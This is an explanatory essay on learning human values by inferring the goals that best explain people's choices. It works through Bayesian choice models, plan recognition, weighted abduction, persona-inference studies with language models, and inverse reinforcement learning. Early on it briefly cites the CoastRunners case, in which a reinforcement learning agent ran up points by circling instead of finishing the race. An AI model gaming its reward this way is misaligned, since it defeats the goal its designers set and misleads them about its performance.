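# Inference to the Best Explanation as a Method for Learning Human Values

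## What it means to infer values by explaining choices

Inference to the best explanation means accepting a hypothesis because it would, if true, explain the evidence better than its rivals. Applied to human values, it means working out what people care about by asking which goals would best explain what they do and say. Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label.

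In a case from the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Ben picks up a can of anchovies, either because he wants anchovies or because he mistook the can for tuna. A machine assistant watching him would see the same movement either way, but how it should help depends on which explanation is right. If he wants anchovies, the assistant should add them to next week's list, but if he wants tuna, it should tell him before he gets to the till. If the assistant knows that Ben hates anchovies, it has some reason to think he picked the can by mistake.

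### Why not write the values down?

Value learning is the general project of getting a machine to find out what people value from evidence, instead of writing the values down for it. Programmers routinely write them down in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most of a numerical reward. This can go badly even in a simple setting. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which one such system never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it run up points by circling and crashing.

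A game score is at least short. De Font-Reaulx's sample of what people value runs from burgers and fast cars to free speech, the survival of the tiger and a goal for Liverpool, and no common denominator is in sight. Most values also never show in anything a person does. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had occasion to run away from one. (He thinks there is more order under the mess than most researchers suppose, since people want many things for the sake of a few others. A machine would still have to infer that order.)

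Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a machine has to infer what a person wants, rather than copy what the person does, when it must do better than the person or act in surroundings the person never faced. For example, an assistant that imitates Ben faithfully will buy the wrong fish whenever he would have.

### Abduction, from Peirce to Harman

The reasoning about Ben is called abduction, a term philosophers use in two senses. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) sets out the schema given by Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the word. Someone notices a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect A.

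Peirce's schema gives us reason only to suspect that a hypothesis is true. In Dellsén's example, a burning object goes out in a vacuum. We would expect this if burning combines the object with oxygen, but also if burning releases a substance called phlogiston into the air, because a vacuum has no air to receive it. The two theories contradict each other, yet both satisfy the schema. Most scholars therefore read Peirce as describing how people come up with hypotheses, which they must test later.

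Even on that reading, the schema has a problem, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* retells. The hypothesis A already appears in the second premise, so somebody must have thought of it before the schema can be applied. A machine that is learning people's values therefore can't get the idea that shoppers misread labels from the schema. Its designers, or its own earlier learning, have to include that idea among the possibilities.

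The modern sense of inference to the best explanation goes back to Gilbert Harman, who named it in a 1965 paper. Several hypotheses will usually explain the evidence, so Harman holds that a person may accept one only when it explains the evidence better than the others would. His examples, which also appear in the Portuguese translation, *Inferência da Melhor Explicação* (Harman, 2018), include a detective who concludes that the butler did it and a listener who decides that a witness is telling the truth. He also includes the inference that matters here, from a person's behaviour to what is going on in their mind.

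In that last case, as Harman describes it, someone touches a hot stove and snatches their hand away, and an onlooker infers that they felt pain. Harman argues that the onlooker knows about the pain only if the pain made the hand move. The same condition applies to Ben's shopping. He might love anchovies but have reached for this can because he thought it was tuna. An assistant that inferred from the reach that he loves anchovies would then be right by luck. An explanation of a choice has to identify what caused it, not just something the person likes.

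Scholars dispute how much Harman owes to Peirce. Some Peirce scholars complain that philosophers of science took over the word "abduction" and changed its meaning. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a chapter on the 1965 paper, replies that Harman claimed only an approximate match with abduction and was not writing history. The method does not depend on how this dispute is settled. Peter Lipton's influential 1991 book describes it in two steps, generating a limited set of competing explanations and then inferring the best of them. Abduction in value learning follows the same steps, with the learner proposing goals that would account for the behaviour and then choosing among them.

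The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the textbook rule for the second step, which is to infer from evidence E and candidate explanations H₁ to Hₙ that the candidate that best explains E is true. Many philosophers find this too strong and would conclude only that the best explanation is probably true, or close to the truth. The list may also leave out the true explanation, such as that Ben is shopping for a neighbour's cat.

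Conclusions drawn by this rule can be withdrawn when new information arrives. In the encyclopedia's example, Tim and Harry have had a row that ended their friendship, and then someone sees them jogging together. The best explanation is that they have made up. If we also learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle, that is no longer the best explanation. Adding premises to a deductive argument never undermines its conclusion, but a value learner must be able to withdraw a conclusion about Ben, because the next thing he does may show that it was wrong.

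### What makes an explanation good

The textbook rule depends on what "best" means. Harman's one-sentence account is that one hypothesis may be better than another because it is simpler, more plausible or less ad hoc, or because it explains more. Philosophers call such features explanatory virtues, and Cabrera, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, collects several later lists of them. Paul Thagard lists consilience (explaining facts of many different kinds), simplicity (needing few extra assumptions) and analogy with familiar mechanisms. Lipton lists mechanism, precision, scope, simplicity, fruitfulness and fit with background belief. The lists overlap a good deal, but philosophers don't always use the same label for the same virtue. Unlike Thagard, Stathis Psillos uses "consilience" to mean fit with what people already know.

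In Ben's case, different explanatory virtues favour different explanations. The simpler explanation is that he wants anchovies, which requires one desire and no error. The tuna explanation requires a desire and a false belief, and the false belief looks ad hoc if the only reason to assume it is to preserve the theory that he likes tuna. But suppose his last six receipts all show tuna, and his basket already holds mayonnaise, sweetcorn and a loaf. The tuna explanation now covers more of the facts and fits better with what the assistant knew before, and the extra assumption starts to look like a minor drawback.

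Harman did not say how to weigh the virtues of an explanation, and *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* notes that the weights might vary from one context or scientist to another. A programmer has to choose some weights. Basing them on people's own sense of a good explanation is risky, because the psychologist Tania Lombrozo found in 2007 that people sometimes grossly overrate the probability of simpler explanations.

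### States, rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann use terms precise enough to program with. A state is a situation a person can be in, and an action is something they can do there. When Ben stands facing the shelf, his actions include taking the anchovies, taking the tuna and walking on. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after he acts. A policy, written π, specifies which action he takes in each state. A reward function, R, assigns each combination of state and action a number for how good it is to him, which in their set-up lies between −1 and 1.

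Between what Ben wants and what he does stands the planner, p. It takes in a reward function and puts out a policy, so that

p(R) = π.

The planner, p, includes all of Ben's good sense and biases, as well as his misreading of the label. Someone who watches Ben for long enough can learn π. The learner's goal is to find R, and inferring R from π requires some idea of p.

A common guess about p is the Boltzmann choice model, which assumes that people choose better options more often without always choosing the best one. The probability of choosing option a is

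P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(b)),

where the sum runs over every available option b. The number β measures how rational the person is. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, choice is completely random when β is zero and approaches perfect optimality as β grows without limit. Take a shopper for whom strawberry jam is worth 1 and plum jam 0. With β at 1 she picks strawberry about 73% of the time, and with β at 3 about 95%. In tasks that take many steps, the long-run value of an action replaces its immediate reward in the formula.

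The model comes from mathematical psychology. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on predicting human behaviour for robotics, derives it from R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, under which the chance of choosing an option is its share of the total desirability of all the options. Making desirability an exponential function of reward gives the formula above. The derivation also leads to a known defect. If a second, identical jar of plum jam is put on the shelf and β is 1, the chance of the shopper choosing strawberry falls from 73% to 58%, even though the shopper's tastes haven't changed.

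Another limit matters more for someone like Ben. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that the Boltzmann model captures a person's inability to optimise fully, not learning or exploration. The model treats errors as random, but human errors often have a pattern, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that repeated mistakes distort the inference. If two labels look alike and Ben picks the anchovies by mistake every Thursday, a learner using this model will conclude that he likes anchovies.

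### Bayes' rule

A choice model gives the probability of an action once the goals are known. The learner needs to go the other way, from the action to the goals, and Bayes' rule makes the turn. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

Pr(H | E) = Pr(E | H) × Pr(H) / Pr(E).

Pr(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. Pr(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result, Pr(H | E), is the posterior. Dividing by Pr(E), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the posteriors of all the rival hypotheses add up to one. Dellsén describes the rule for belief that Bayesians attach to this theorem, which is that a rational person who learns E and nothing else takes the posterior as their new degree of confidence in H.

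In the jam shelf example, suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a stranger: strawberry is worth 1 to her and plum 0, or the reverse. It gives each a prior of one half and uses the Boltzmann model with β at 1 for the likelihoods. After she picks strawberry once, the first hypothesis has a probability of 73%. Each further pick of strawberry multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so after three picks in total they are roughly 20 to 1, or 95%. The calculation is easy because somebody has already settled the hard parts: which hypotheses to consider, what priors to give them, and how the stranger turns her tastes into choices.

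### When the evidence runs out

Observing more shopping trips settles the question about jam, but it may not settle the one about Ben. He would reach for the can if he liked anchovies and read labels correctly, but also if he liked tuna and misread them. This problem, where several hypotheses fit all the evidence equally well, is called underdetermination.

Sometimes the ambiguity is temporary. If Ben opens the can at home, pulls a face and looks at the label again, the tuna explanation becomes more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a case where further observation can't help. They give the learner a person's entire policy from the start, so it can already predict everything he will do. In Ben's case, the learner would still have to separate what he wants from how he pursues it.

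Defenders of explanatory inference can reply that two hypotheses may make exactly the same predictions and still differ in how well they explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory, which agree in their predictions. Philosophers of science have argued that relativity is more worthy of belief, mostly because it does without the ether. If that reasoning is sound in physics, a learner could perhaps prefer one division of Ben's policy to another on similar grounds. But it is far from certain that the reasoning is sound in physics, and even less certain that it extends to people. Armstrong and Mindermann deny that simplicity can settle which division to prefer.

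### Which values, and how many of them

"Values" here means psychological facts about a person, and de Font-Reaulx lets readers substitute "desire" or "preference". Formally, he pairs an outcome with a number for how the person would judge it if they encountered it, so someone can value things they have never thought about. A machine could therefore be entirely right about a person's values even if those values are bad or rest on a mistake. He imagines a smoker who values smoking only because he wrongly believes it hardly affects his health. A good explanation of the man's behaviour would include both the value and the false belief behind it. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the machine should then help him smoke, and finding the explanation does not answer that question.

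Value learners can also differ in how much they try to learn. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay by an AI control researcher, describes two ends of a spectrum. A narrow learner infers the goals someone is pursuing at the moment, such as booking an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without adding new ones. An ambitious learner infers preferences about the very long term, well enough to continue pursuing a person's aims after their death or, if humanity disappeared, to rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. A narrow learner might infer what Ben wants for lunch, while an ambitious one would also infer what he would want to happen to the oceans.

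The essay presents the ambitious project as appealing in theory but very hard, because it covers questions on which people are unsure and contradict themselves, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. Its author also doubts that "what I want" always refers to a single thing. Narrow learning looks more tractable, but it may be too limited. A clever enough machine could make far better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use that ability for more than catching small slips. The essay argues that some ordinary goals also give a machine room to use that ability, such as people's wish to stay in control of the AI systems they use and to understand better what they want. A machine that learned those goals properly could pursue them with all its ingenuity and leave the large questions to people.

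Inferring values by explaining choices gives another reason to start with narrow values. Ben's choice of a can of fish is decent evidence of what he wants for lunch, but almost no evidence of what he wants for the oceans. The further a learner goes beyond the choices it has seen, the more its conclusions depend on its priors and its standards of good explanation, and the less they depend on Ben.

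### A family of methods

Inference to the best explanation is not a single algorithm. Even in the philosophy of science, Cabrera reports, Psillos treats it as a general type of inference that takes a different form for each conception of explanation. There are three views of how to infer values. On the explanatory view, the learner chooses the goals that best explain what a person does and says, judging explanations by virtues such as simplicity and scope. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that fits the person's behaviour, usually assuming in advance how the person plans. In Bayesian theory of mind, the learner infers beliefs and desires together, using Bayes' rule to work out which combinations are probable given the behaviour.

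These methods can reach different conclusions about Ben. The simplest form of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act effectively to get what they want, so it infers that he likes anchovies. A Bayesian theory of mind includes the possibility that he misread the label, with a prior probability set by its designers. An explanatory learner compares full explanations that cover the label, the basket and the receipts, and its conclusion depends on how its designers defined a good explanation.

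## The explanatory view: choose the goals that make best sense of what people do

AI researchers were building explanatory learners long before anyone spoke of value learning. From the 1980s they worked on plan recognition, writing programs that took in a person's actions, observed or described in a story, and tried to work out what the person was trying to do. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller 2013, first published in 1999) credits Eugene Charniak with being the first to argue that plan recognition was a form of abduction. *Probabilistic Abduction for Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman 1991) divided the task much as Lipton divides inference to the best explanation. A program has to construct plans that could explain the actions and then select the best.

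For some years, researchers took the best explanation to be the smallest one. In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen defined plan recognition as finding the smallest set of goals that accounts for every action observed. In an example from Goldman and colleagues, an operator on a space station opens a panel and starts generator B. Both steps belong to a plan for getting more electrical power, and also to a plan for raising the oxygen level that ends with starting the oxygen generator. Either goal alone explains both steps, so Kautz and Allen's method can't choose between them. This is true even if the oxygen level has just dropped, because the method's result depends only on the number of goals, not on how likely each one is.

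### Paying for assumptions

Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues at SRI, a research institute in California, developed a finer measure, weighted abduction, for a project on understanding texts. Their *Interpretation As Abduction* (1993) treats interpreting a text as finding the assumptions with the lowest total penalty that, together with shared knowledge, would make the text true. In *Weighted Abduction For Plan Ascription* (1992), Appelt and Pollack applied the method to observed behaviour and argued that it suits reasoning about what is in someone's mind.

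The method starts from the observations that need explaining. Each has a penalty, which applies if the program accepts the observation without explaining it. The program also has rules that run from causes to effects, and every condition in a rule has a weight. It works backwards from an observation to a rule whose effect matches it. It can then either assume each of the rule's conditions, with a penalty equal to the observation's penalty multiplied by the condition's weight, or explain the condition by further rules. A condition already known to be true adds no penalty, and the penalty for a condition that helps explain two observations is counted only once. The best explanation is the proof with the lowest total penalty.

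Say the assistant sees Ben take the anchovies and notices mayonnaise in his basket, and each observation has a price of 10. Three rules with invented weights are enough:

- If Ben wants anchovies (0.8), he takes the anchovies.
- If Ben wants tuna (0.6) and misreads the label (0.5), he takes the anchovies.
- If Ben wants tuna (0.6), he buys mayonnaise.

When the assistant has only the can to explain, assuming that Ben wants anchovies carries a penalty of 8. Assuming that he wants tuna and misread the label carries a penalty of 6 + 5 = 11, which is more than the 10 for leaving the can unexplained, so the assistant concludes that he wants anchovies. When it must also explain the mayonnaise, the smallest addition to the anchovy explanation is that Ben wants tuna as well, which brings the total to 8 + 6 = 14. If he wants tuna and misread the label, the same desire for tuna helps explain both observations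 and the total stays at 11, so the assistant switches to that explanation. If old receipts have already established that he wants tuna, that desire adds no penalty, and the misreading adds 5, compared with 8 for wanting anchovies.

Harman left open how to trade simplicity against scope, and the program does this by adding up weighted penalties. The weights are the weak point, since nobody can look up the right penalty for a misread label. A programmer who dislikes the program's conclusion can always adjust a weight until the conclusion changes.

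Charniak and Goldman's answer was to use probabilities. *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* (2013, first published in 1989) observes that every abductive task combines many pieces of evidence into a conclusion that is probable but not certain, and that probability theory is the obvious tool for this. Suppose one shopper in 20 at this shelf wants anchovies and always takes them. Six in 20 want tuna, and one in 100 of those picks up anchovies by mistake. The probability that a shopper wants anchovies and takes them is 0.05, and the probability that a shopper wants tuna but takes anchovies is 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003, so the odds are about 17 to 1 that Ben wanted anchovies. But if people who want tuna are 20 times as likely as people who want anchovies to have Ben's other groceries in their basket, the odds become 6 to 5 that he wanted tuna.

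This change improves the costs by defining each one as the negative logarithm of a probability. Multiplying probabilities then corresponds to adding costs, so the explanation with the lowest total cost is also the most probable. Goldman and colleagues note that smaller explanations are still preferred when the competing hypotheses are equally likely, because each extra assumption multiplies the probability by a number below one. Probabilities can also be checked against data. For example, the shop could count how often people pick up the wrong can.

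Nobody has collected statistics on most of everyday life. Charniak and Goldman admit that they would like statistics for the probabilities they need but "have no idea how to go about doing this". They use reasonable guesses instead, which is roughly what the designers of weighted abduction did. Because Charniak and Goldman are guessing probabilities, their guesses at least have a definite meaning, so somebody could check them later.

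### Words, silence and failure

A learner that looks for explanations can learn from any fact that one goal would make more likely than another. This is a large advantage over imitation, which can learn only from actions, and usefully only from successful ones.

Words need different handling from actions because speakers and writers choose what to mention. Charniak and Goldman illustrate this with a story in which there is a rope in the closet and Jack kills himself. A reader connects the two at once, but someone who knew a real Jack would make much less of the rope, because many closets contain one. If an author is k times as likely to mention an object that plays a part in someone's plan as to mention an object picked at random, then by Bayes' rule the mention makes it k times as probable that the object plays a part. The same reasoning applies when a person talks to an assistant. If Ben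 remarks at the fish shelf that he has just got a cat, the cat probably has something to do with the fish, and the assistant learns more from the remark than it would from seeing a cat in his kitchen.

Things a person does *not* do are evidence too. On the space station, the operator has opened the panel and started generator B, and the two goals are equally probable. The operator then does other things but does not start the oxygen generator. Suppose an operator who wanted oxygen would have an even chance of starting it at each step, and the other actions fit both goals equally well. After three steps in which the operator does not start it, the probability that oxygen was the goal has fallen from one half to one ninth. Goldman and colleagues point out that earlier systems could not reason like this because they had no way to represent that an action had not happened *yet*. Their own model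 follows a plan through time and keeps a list of the actions the person could take next. If an action stays on the list too long, the plan that requires it becomes less probable.

Failed attempts are perhaps the clearest case. Suppose Ben rattles the fishmonger's locked door at five past six. An assistant that imitated him would learn to rattle doors, while one that looked for an explanation would conclude that he wanted fish and thought the shop was still open. The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff reported in 1995 that 18-month-old children can work out what an adult was trying to do even when the adult fails.

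A machine assistant has to discount the results of its own help as evidence of what a person wants. If it adds a can of tuna to Ben's online basket, it must not later treat the tuna as a sign of what he wanted. Goldman and colleagues found no earlier plan recognition system that handled this properly. They borrowed a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes observing that something is true from making it true.

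### Explaining one value by another

All these programs look for the immediate goal of an action. De Font-Reaulx also wants to find what explains that goal. A learner has to use the values people show in their actions to infer the many they never show, which he calls the value generalisation problem. Statistics are sometimes enough. Spotify, for example, can use what similar listeners enjoy to predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard. But statistical prediction requires precedents, and there are none for a new technology or a new kind of catastrophe.

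People can infer some of a stranger's values without having seen the stranger do anything. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He assumes that the cousin wants to stay healthy and uninjured, and that a scorpion threatens both. This is the same reasoning people use when they explain an action by a goal, except that one value explains another. A learner that knows the more basic value can work out the ones that depend on it.

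His formula for this is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

V(o) is the total value of an outcome o to the person, and r(o) is what o is worth to them for its own sake. Each xᵢ is a further outcome that o affects. The impact of o on an outcome x is the expected value of x's turning out one way or the other if o happens, minus the same quantity if o doesn't:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)].

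The symbol ¬ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Since the two probabilities in each bracket add up to one, the formula reduces to

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(¬x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | ¬o)],

which is how much x matters to the person, multiplied by how much they think o changes the chance of x.

De Font-Reaulx's example is a woman called Miriam who gets a flu jab. He gives no figures, so suppose that catching flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it is worth 0. She believes the jab cuts her chance of flu from 0.15 to 0.05, and the jab itself, with the queue and the sore arm, is worth −2. The impact is −100 × (0.05 − 0.15) = 10, so getting vaccinated is worth −2 + 10 = 8.

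The learner usually has to work backwards from choices to values. Suppose it observes Miriam accept the jab and has to infer the value she places on flu, V(flu). If she accepts only when the total is above zero, then −2 − 0.1 × V(flu) > 0, so V(flu) must be less than −20. This choice gives only an upper limit. If Miriam would turn down a different jab that gave the same protection but had −12 in place of the −2, the learner could infer that V(flu) is between −120 and −20.

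A program that does this calculation must avoid mistaking correlation for causation and counting the same effect twice. People at high risk of flu are more likely to get vaccinated, so flu may be common among the vaccinated even though the jab works. De Font-Reaulx therefore uses Pearl's distinction again, replacing the ordinary conditional probabilities with probabilities of what would happen if someone *made* o true. The sum must also include only the outcomes that o affects directly. Suppose 40 of the 100 points of misery in flu come from missing work. A learner that counted the jab's effect on flu and then separately its effect on missed work would count those 40 points twice, and would value the jab at 12 instead of 8.

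If a nasal spray comes out that protects as well as the jab without a sore arm or any other drawback, a learner that has recorded only "vaccination: 8" can't tell what the spray would be worth to Miriam. A learner that has recorded why she wants the jab can work out that the spray would be worth 10 to her, and that the jab would be worth −2 if she were already immune, so she'd be right to skip it. De Font-Reaulx complains that inverse reinforcement learning often loses this information, since it may record vaccination as something Miriam finds rewarding in itself.

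Miriam can also correct a reason, which she can't do with a bare score of 8, though people can misjudge their own motives. For example, if an assistant tells her that it booked the jab because she wants to avoid flu, she can reply that she only gets it because her employer insists.

### Does it reach the values nobody has shown?

De Font-Reaulx concludes that this structure makes it possible to solve the generalisation problem. He offers an argument and a formula rather than an experiment. He also cites a good deal of neuroscience in which the brain appears to compute expected values in a common currency of subjective value. This research supports the claim that people's values have this structure, but it doesn't show that a machine could work out the structure of a particular person's values by observing that person from outside.

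Judging by the formula, the method should work when nearly all the terms in the sum have the same sign. For the scorpion, every term is negative, because it may sting, is frightening, and will keep the cousin awake. A learner could get the size of every term badly wrong and still conclude that the cousin doesn't want the scorpion. A large catastrophe is similar, because it would damage nearly everything people care about. De Font-Reaulx takes this as good news for AI safety, and he seems to be right about this.

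Miriam's jab is a harder case, because its terms have different signs. Suppose the learner thinks flu is worth −40 to her when it is really worth −100. It then values the jab she had at 2 instead of 8, but still recommends it. For a jab whose drawbacks are worth −5 to her, the learner calculates −5 + 4 = −1 and advises against it, although its true value to her is −5 + 10 = 5. Most decisions on which people would want a machine's advice are more like the jab than the scorpion, because they have both benefits and drawbacks.

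Getting the basic value wrong is worse. Miriam might not much mind having flu, but have the jab to protect the frail grandmother she visits every Sunday. A learner could wrongly infer from that choice that she hates being ill. If a new pill relieved the symptoms of flu but left the patient infectious, the learner would recommend it, and Miriam would have no use for it. De Font-Reaulx compares a person's values to a jigsaw, in which each piece helps to place the others. The comparison fits when the learner observes many choices that depend on the same value. A wrong guess about the grandmother, for example, would soon conflict with how Miriam behaves when her grandmother is away. For an outcome without precedent, the learner may have no related choices to check its guess against.

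Assumptions about beliefs can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Miriam thinks flu jabs barely work, and that this one would cut her risk only from 0.15 to 0.14. To her the jab is worth −2 + 1 = −1, so she declines. A learner that assumes she shares its own belief that the jab would cut her risk to 0.05 will conclude that flu is worth more than −20 to her, when it is worth −100. It may then stop warning her about colleagues with a cough. *A Model Of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between The Beliefs of Actors and Observers* identified this problem in conversational programs, which assumed that the person and the program had the same beliefs about what actions do, and argues that the inference often fails as a result. The problem is harder for outcomes Miriam has never thought about, because she may have no beliefs about them. The learner then has to guess what she would believe as well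 as what she would want.

Another gap is the term r(o), the value an outcome has for its own sake, which nothing in the sum predicts. Suppose someone is offered lab-grown meat for the first time. A learner may know exactly how much she cares about animals, her health and her food bill, and calculate that she will value the meat highly, but she may find it disgusting. Value-to-value inference can therefore predict the value of new outcomes that matter to people because of their effects. For outcomes that people would love or hate in themselves, the learner still needs to see their reaction or ask them.

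### Language models that guess at reasons

Early plan recognisers needed hand-written rules about why people do things, but a language model can produce plausible reasons when asked. Companies train chatbots on preference data, which records which of two answers people preferred but not why. Researchers have begun to use language models to suggest the missing reasons.

In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models to explain why someone would prefer one answer to another. Each model saw a prompt and two answers, and wrote a one-sentence description of a person, a "persona", who would prefer a specified answer. A typical persona is direct and likes concise information. The researchers took 300 pairs of answers from each of four datasets and asked for two personas per pair, one who would prefer the answer most people had chosen and one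 who would prefer the answer they had rejected.

Another model, GPT-4o, read each persona and predicted which answer such a person would prefer. The persona counted as accurate if GPT-4o picked the intended answer. The best model, Llama-3.1-405B, scored 91%, and GPT-4o's judgements agreed with those of three doctoral students 90% of the time.

This tests whether the persona would explain the choice if it were true, not whether it is true of the person who chose. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that many personas explain the same preference, so they "lack ground truth". In their example, a person who asks what to eat tonight and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak" may be a vegetarian, or may like enthusiasm or short answers. Llama-3.1-405B also explained the answers people rejected almost as well as the ones they chose, with a gap in accuracy of only 0.06. This suited the researchers' purpose,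 which was to find minority tastes that the data hide. But when a method can explain either choice almost equally well, its explanation of the one a person made is little evidence of what that person values.

The personas were still useful. The researchers used them to train a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to fit its answers to a persona. They compared it with a model trained in the standard way on the same preferences without personas, using direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the answers people chose and less likely to give the ones they rejected. Both models received a persona with each test question. A judge model rated the persona-trained model's answers as a better fit to the persona in 46% of comparisons and a worse fit in 27%, with the rest ties. These ratings are rough, since the judge agreed with two of the researchers only 62% of the time. Eight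 students then wrote 144 personas of their own and rated the answers. They found the persona-trained model clearly better at adapting to them on one dataset and slightly better on the other. So a machine can learn from invented reasons how to serve people who state their real ones, but the system did not have to infer the students' real reasons, because the students supplied them.

*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that must infer a persona from a person's past choices and also use it to predict what that person will choose in new conversations. A language model reads each past choice and turns the likely reason for it into a string of numbers instead of a sentence. The system matches these strings to the nearest entries in a shared codebook of persona types, learned from many people's choices. It combines the result with the new conversation and writes a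 description of what the person will want there. Another language model reads the description and predicts which of two answers the person preferred.

The researchers tested it on people who were absent from the training data. One dataset, Prism, comes from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and the other, Arena, from visitors to a website who compare anonymous chatbots. These are the percentages of correct predictions, with 95% confidence intervals, when the model GPT-OSS-120B made the final prediction:

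| What the predicting model received | Prism | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 56.30 ± 1.26 | 64.36 ± 3.91 |
| Personas by the method of Balepur and colleagues, written by Llama-3.1-8B | 57.48 ± 1.28 | 63.06 ± 4.13 |
| The same, written by GPT-OSS-120B | 54.00 ± 1.37 | 61.72 ± 4.78 |
| EpiPersona without its abductive module | 57.99 ± 1.13 | 64.36 ± 4.01 |
| EpiPersona | 59.38 ± 1.25 | 66.07 ± 3.98 |

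Guessing would score 50%. On Prism, knowing the person's history in this form improves the model's predictions by about three points over what it could predict about a stranger, a real but small gain. On Arena, the intervals overlap so much that the gain may be due to chance. The abductive module, which turns choices into reasons, accounts for 1.4 points on Prism, and those intervals overlap too. The personas written in plain words by GPT-OSS-120B did worse than no persona. When a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, made the predictions, the same personas helped a little on Prism but still did slightly worse than no persona on Arena.

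EpiPersona's best result is that its accuracy fell by only 0.043 when a new conversation had little in common with a person's earlier ones, while two systems that write their personas in words lost 0.178 and 0.144. This is some evidence that an inferred persona can carry over to unfamiliar situations, though the test covered unfamiliar conversations with a chatbot, not new technologies or catastrophes. However, EpiPersona's personas are strings of numbers, so people can't read them and object as they could to "you like short answers". They can read only the description that the system writes for each new conversation.

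Predicting new choices is a harder test than explaining old ones, so a persona that passes it deserves more trust. But a persona can predict choices correctly for the wrong reason. If vegetarians in the data also tend to like short answers, a system could predict a vegetarian's choices well while mistaking one preference for the other. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Wiring the 'Why'* that higher accuracy on abductive tasks need not mean genuine explanatory inference. To test whether a reason is true, an experimenter has to offer choices on which the rival reasons disagree. The person who preferred "Pizza!" would need only one more question, a choice between "Go and have a pizza", which fits vegetarianism, and "Steak!", which fits a liking for short answers.

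## The inverse reinforcement learning view: find the reward function that fits the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes observed behaviour and looks for a numerical reward function that fits it, rather than for the reasons behind it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and searches for good behaviour.

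Supporters of this view want the reward function because, according to *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), reinforcement learning presupposes that it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Suppose an assistant has learned that Ben takes the second left after the bread, and then the shop moves the fish. That knowledge is now useless. If the assistant has instead learned that Ben values tuna above everything else on the shelf, it can work out a new route.

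People can also show what they want more easily than they can put numbers on it. A driver trades off speed, distance from the car in front, pedestrians, the kerb and perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng can drive competently, but they don't believe they could confidently specify how much weight each factor should get. They suggest that the true reward is perhaps the driver's "personal happiness", which a programmer can't readily turn into a reward function.

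### What it takes for a reward to fit

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit the behaviour of someone who always acts optimally. Call the action that the person takes in each state a₁. A reward function R fits if, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. R is a column of numbers, one reward for each state. P_a₁ is a table of the probabilities of each next state when the person does what they usually do. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward worth less for every step the person waits for it. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a column of numbers unchanged. The inverse (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ equals I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …, so it adds up the probabilities of being in each state now, after one step, after two steps and so on, with later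 steps counting for less. Multiplying it by R gives V, the long-run value of each state to a person who carries on as usual.

The first bracket compares the next state after the usual action with the next state after a single departure, action a. The whole condition therefore requires that no single departure leads, on average, to a state with a higher long-run value than the usual action does. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this requirement from Richard Bellman's condition for an optimal policy. The reward of the current state cancels out because the person collects it whichever action they take.

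A small game shows how little the condition rules out. A player moves a counter along a row of three cells with two keys, left and right, and always presses right. In the last cell the right key leaves the counter where it is, and in the first cell the left key does the same. With γ at 0.5, the long-run values are

V₃ = 2R₃, V₂ = R₂ + R₃, V₁ = R₁ + 0.5R₂ + 0.5R₃.

Pressing right is optimal if V₂ ≥ V₁, V₃ ≥ V₁ and V₃ ≥ V₂. These inequalities hold exactly when R₃ is at least R₂ and R₁ is at most the average of R₂ and R₃.

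A reward of 1 for the last cell and 0 for the others meets both requirements. So does (0.5, 0.2, 1), under which the player prefers the first cell to the second but still leaves the first. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because every action is then as good as pressing right.

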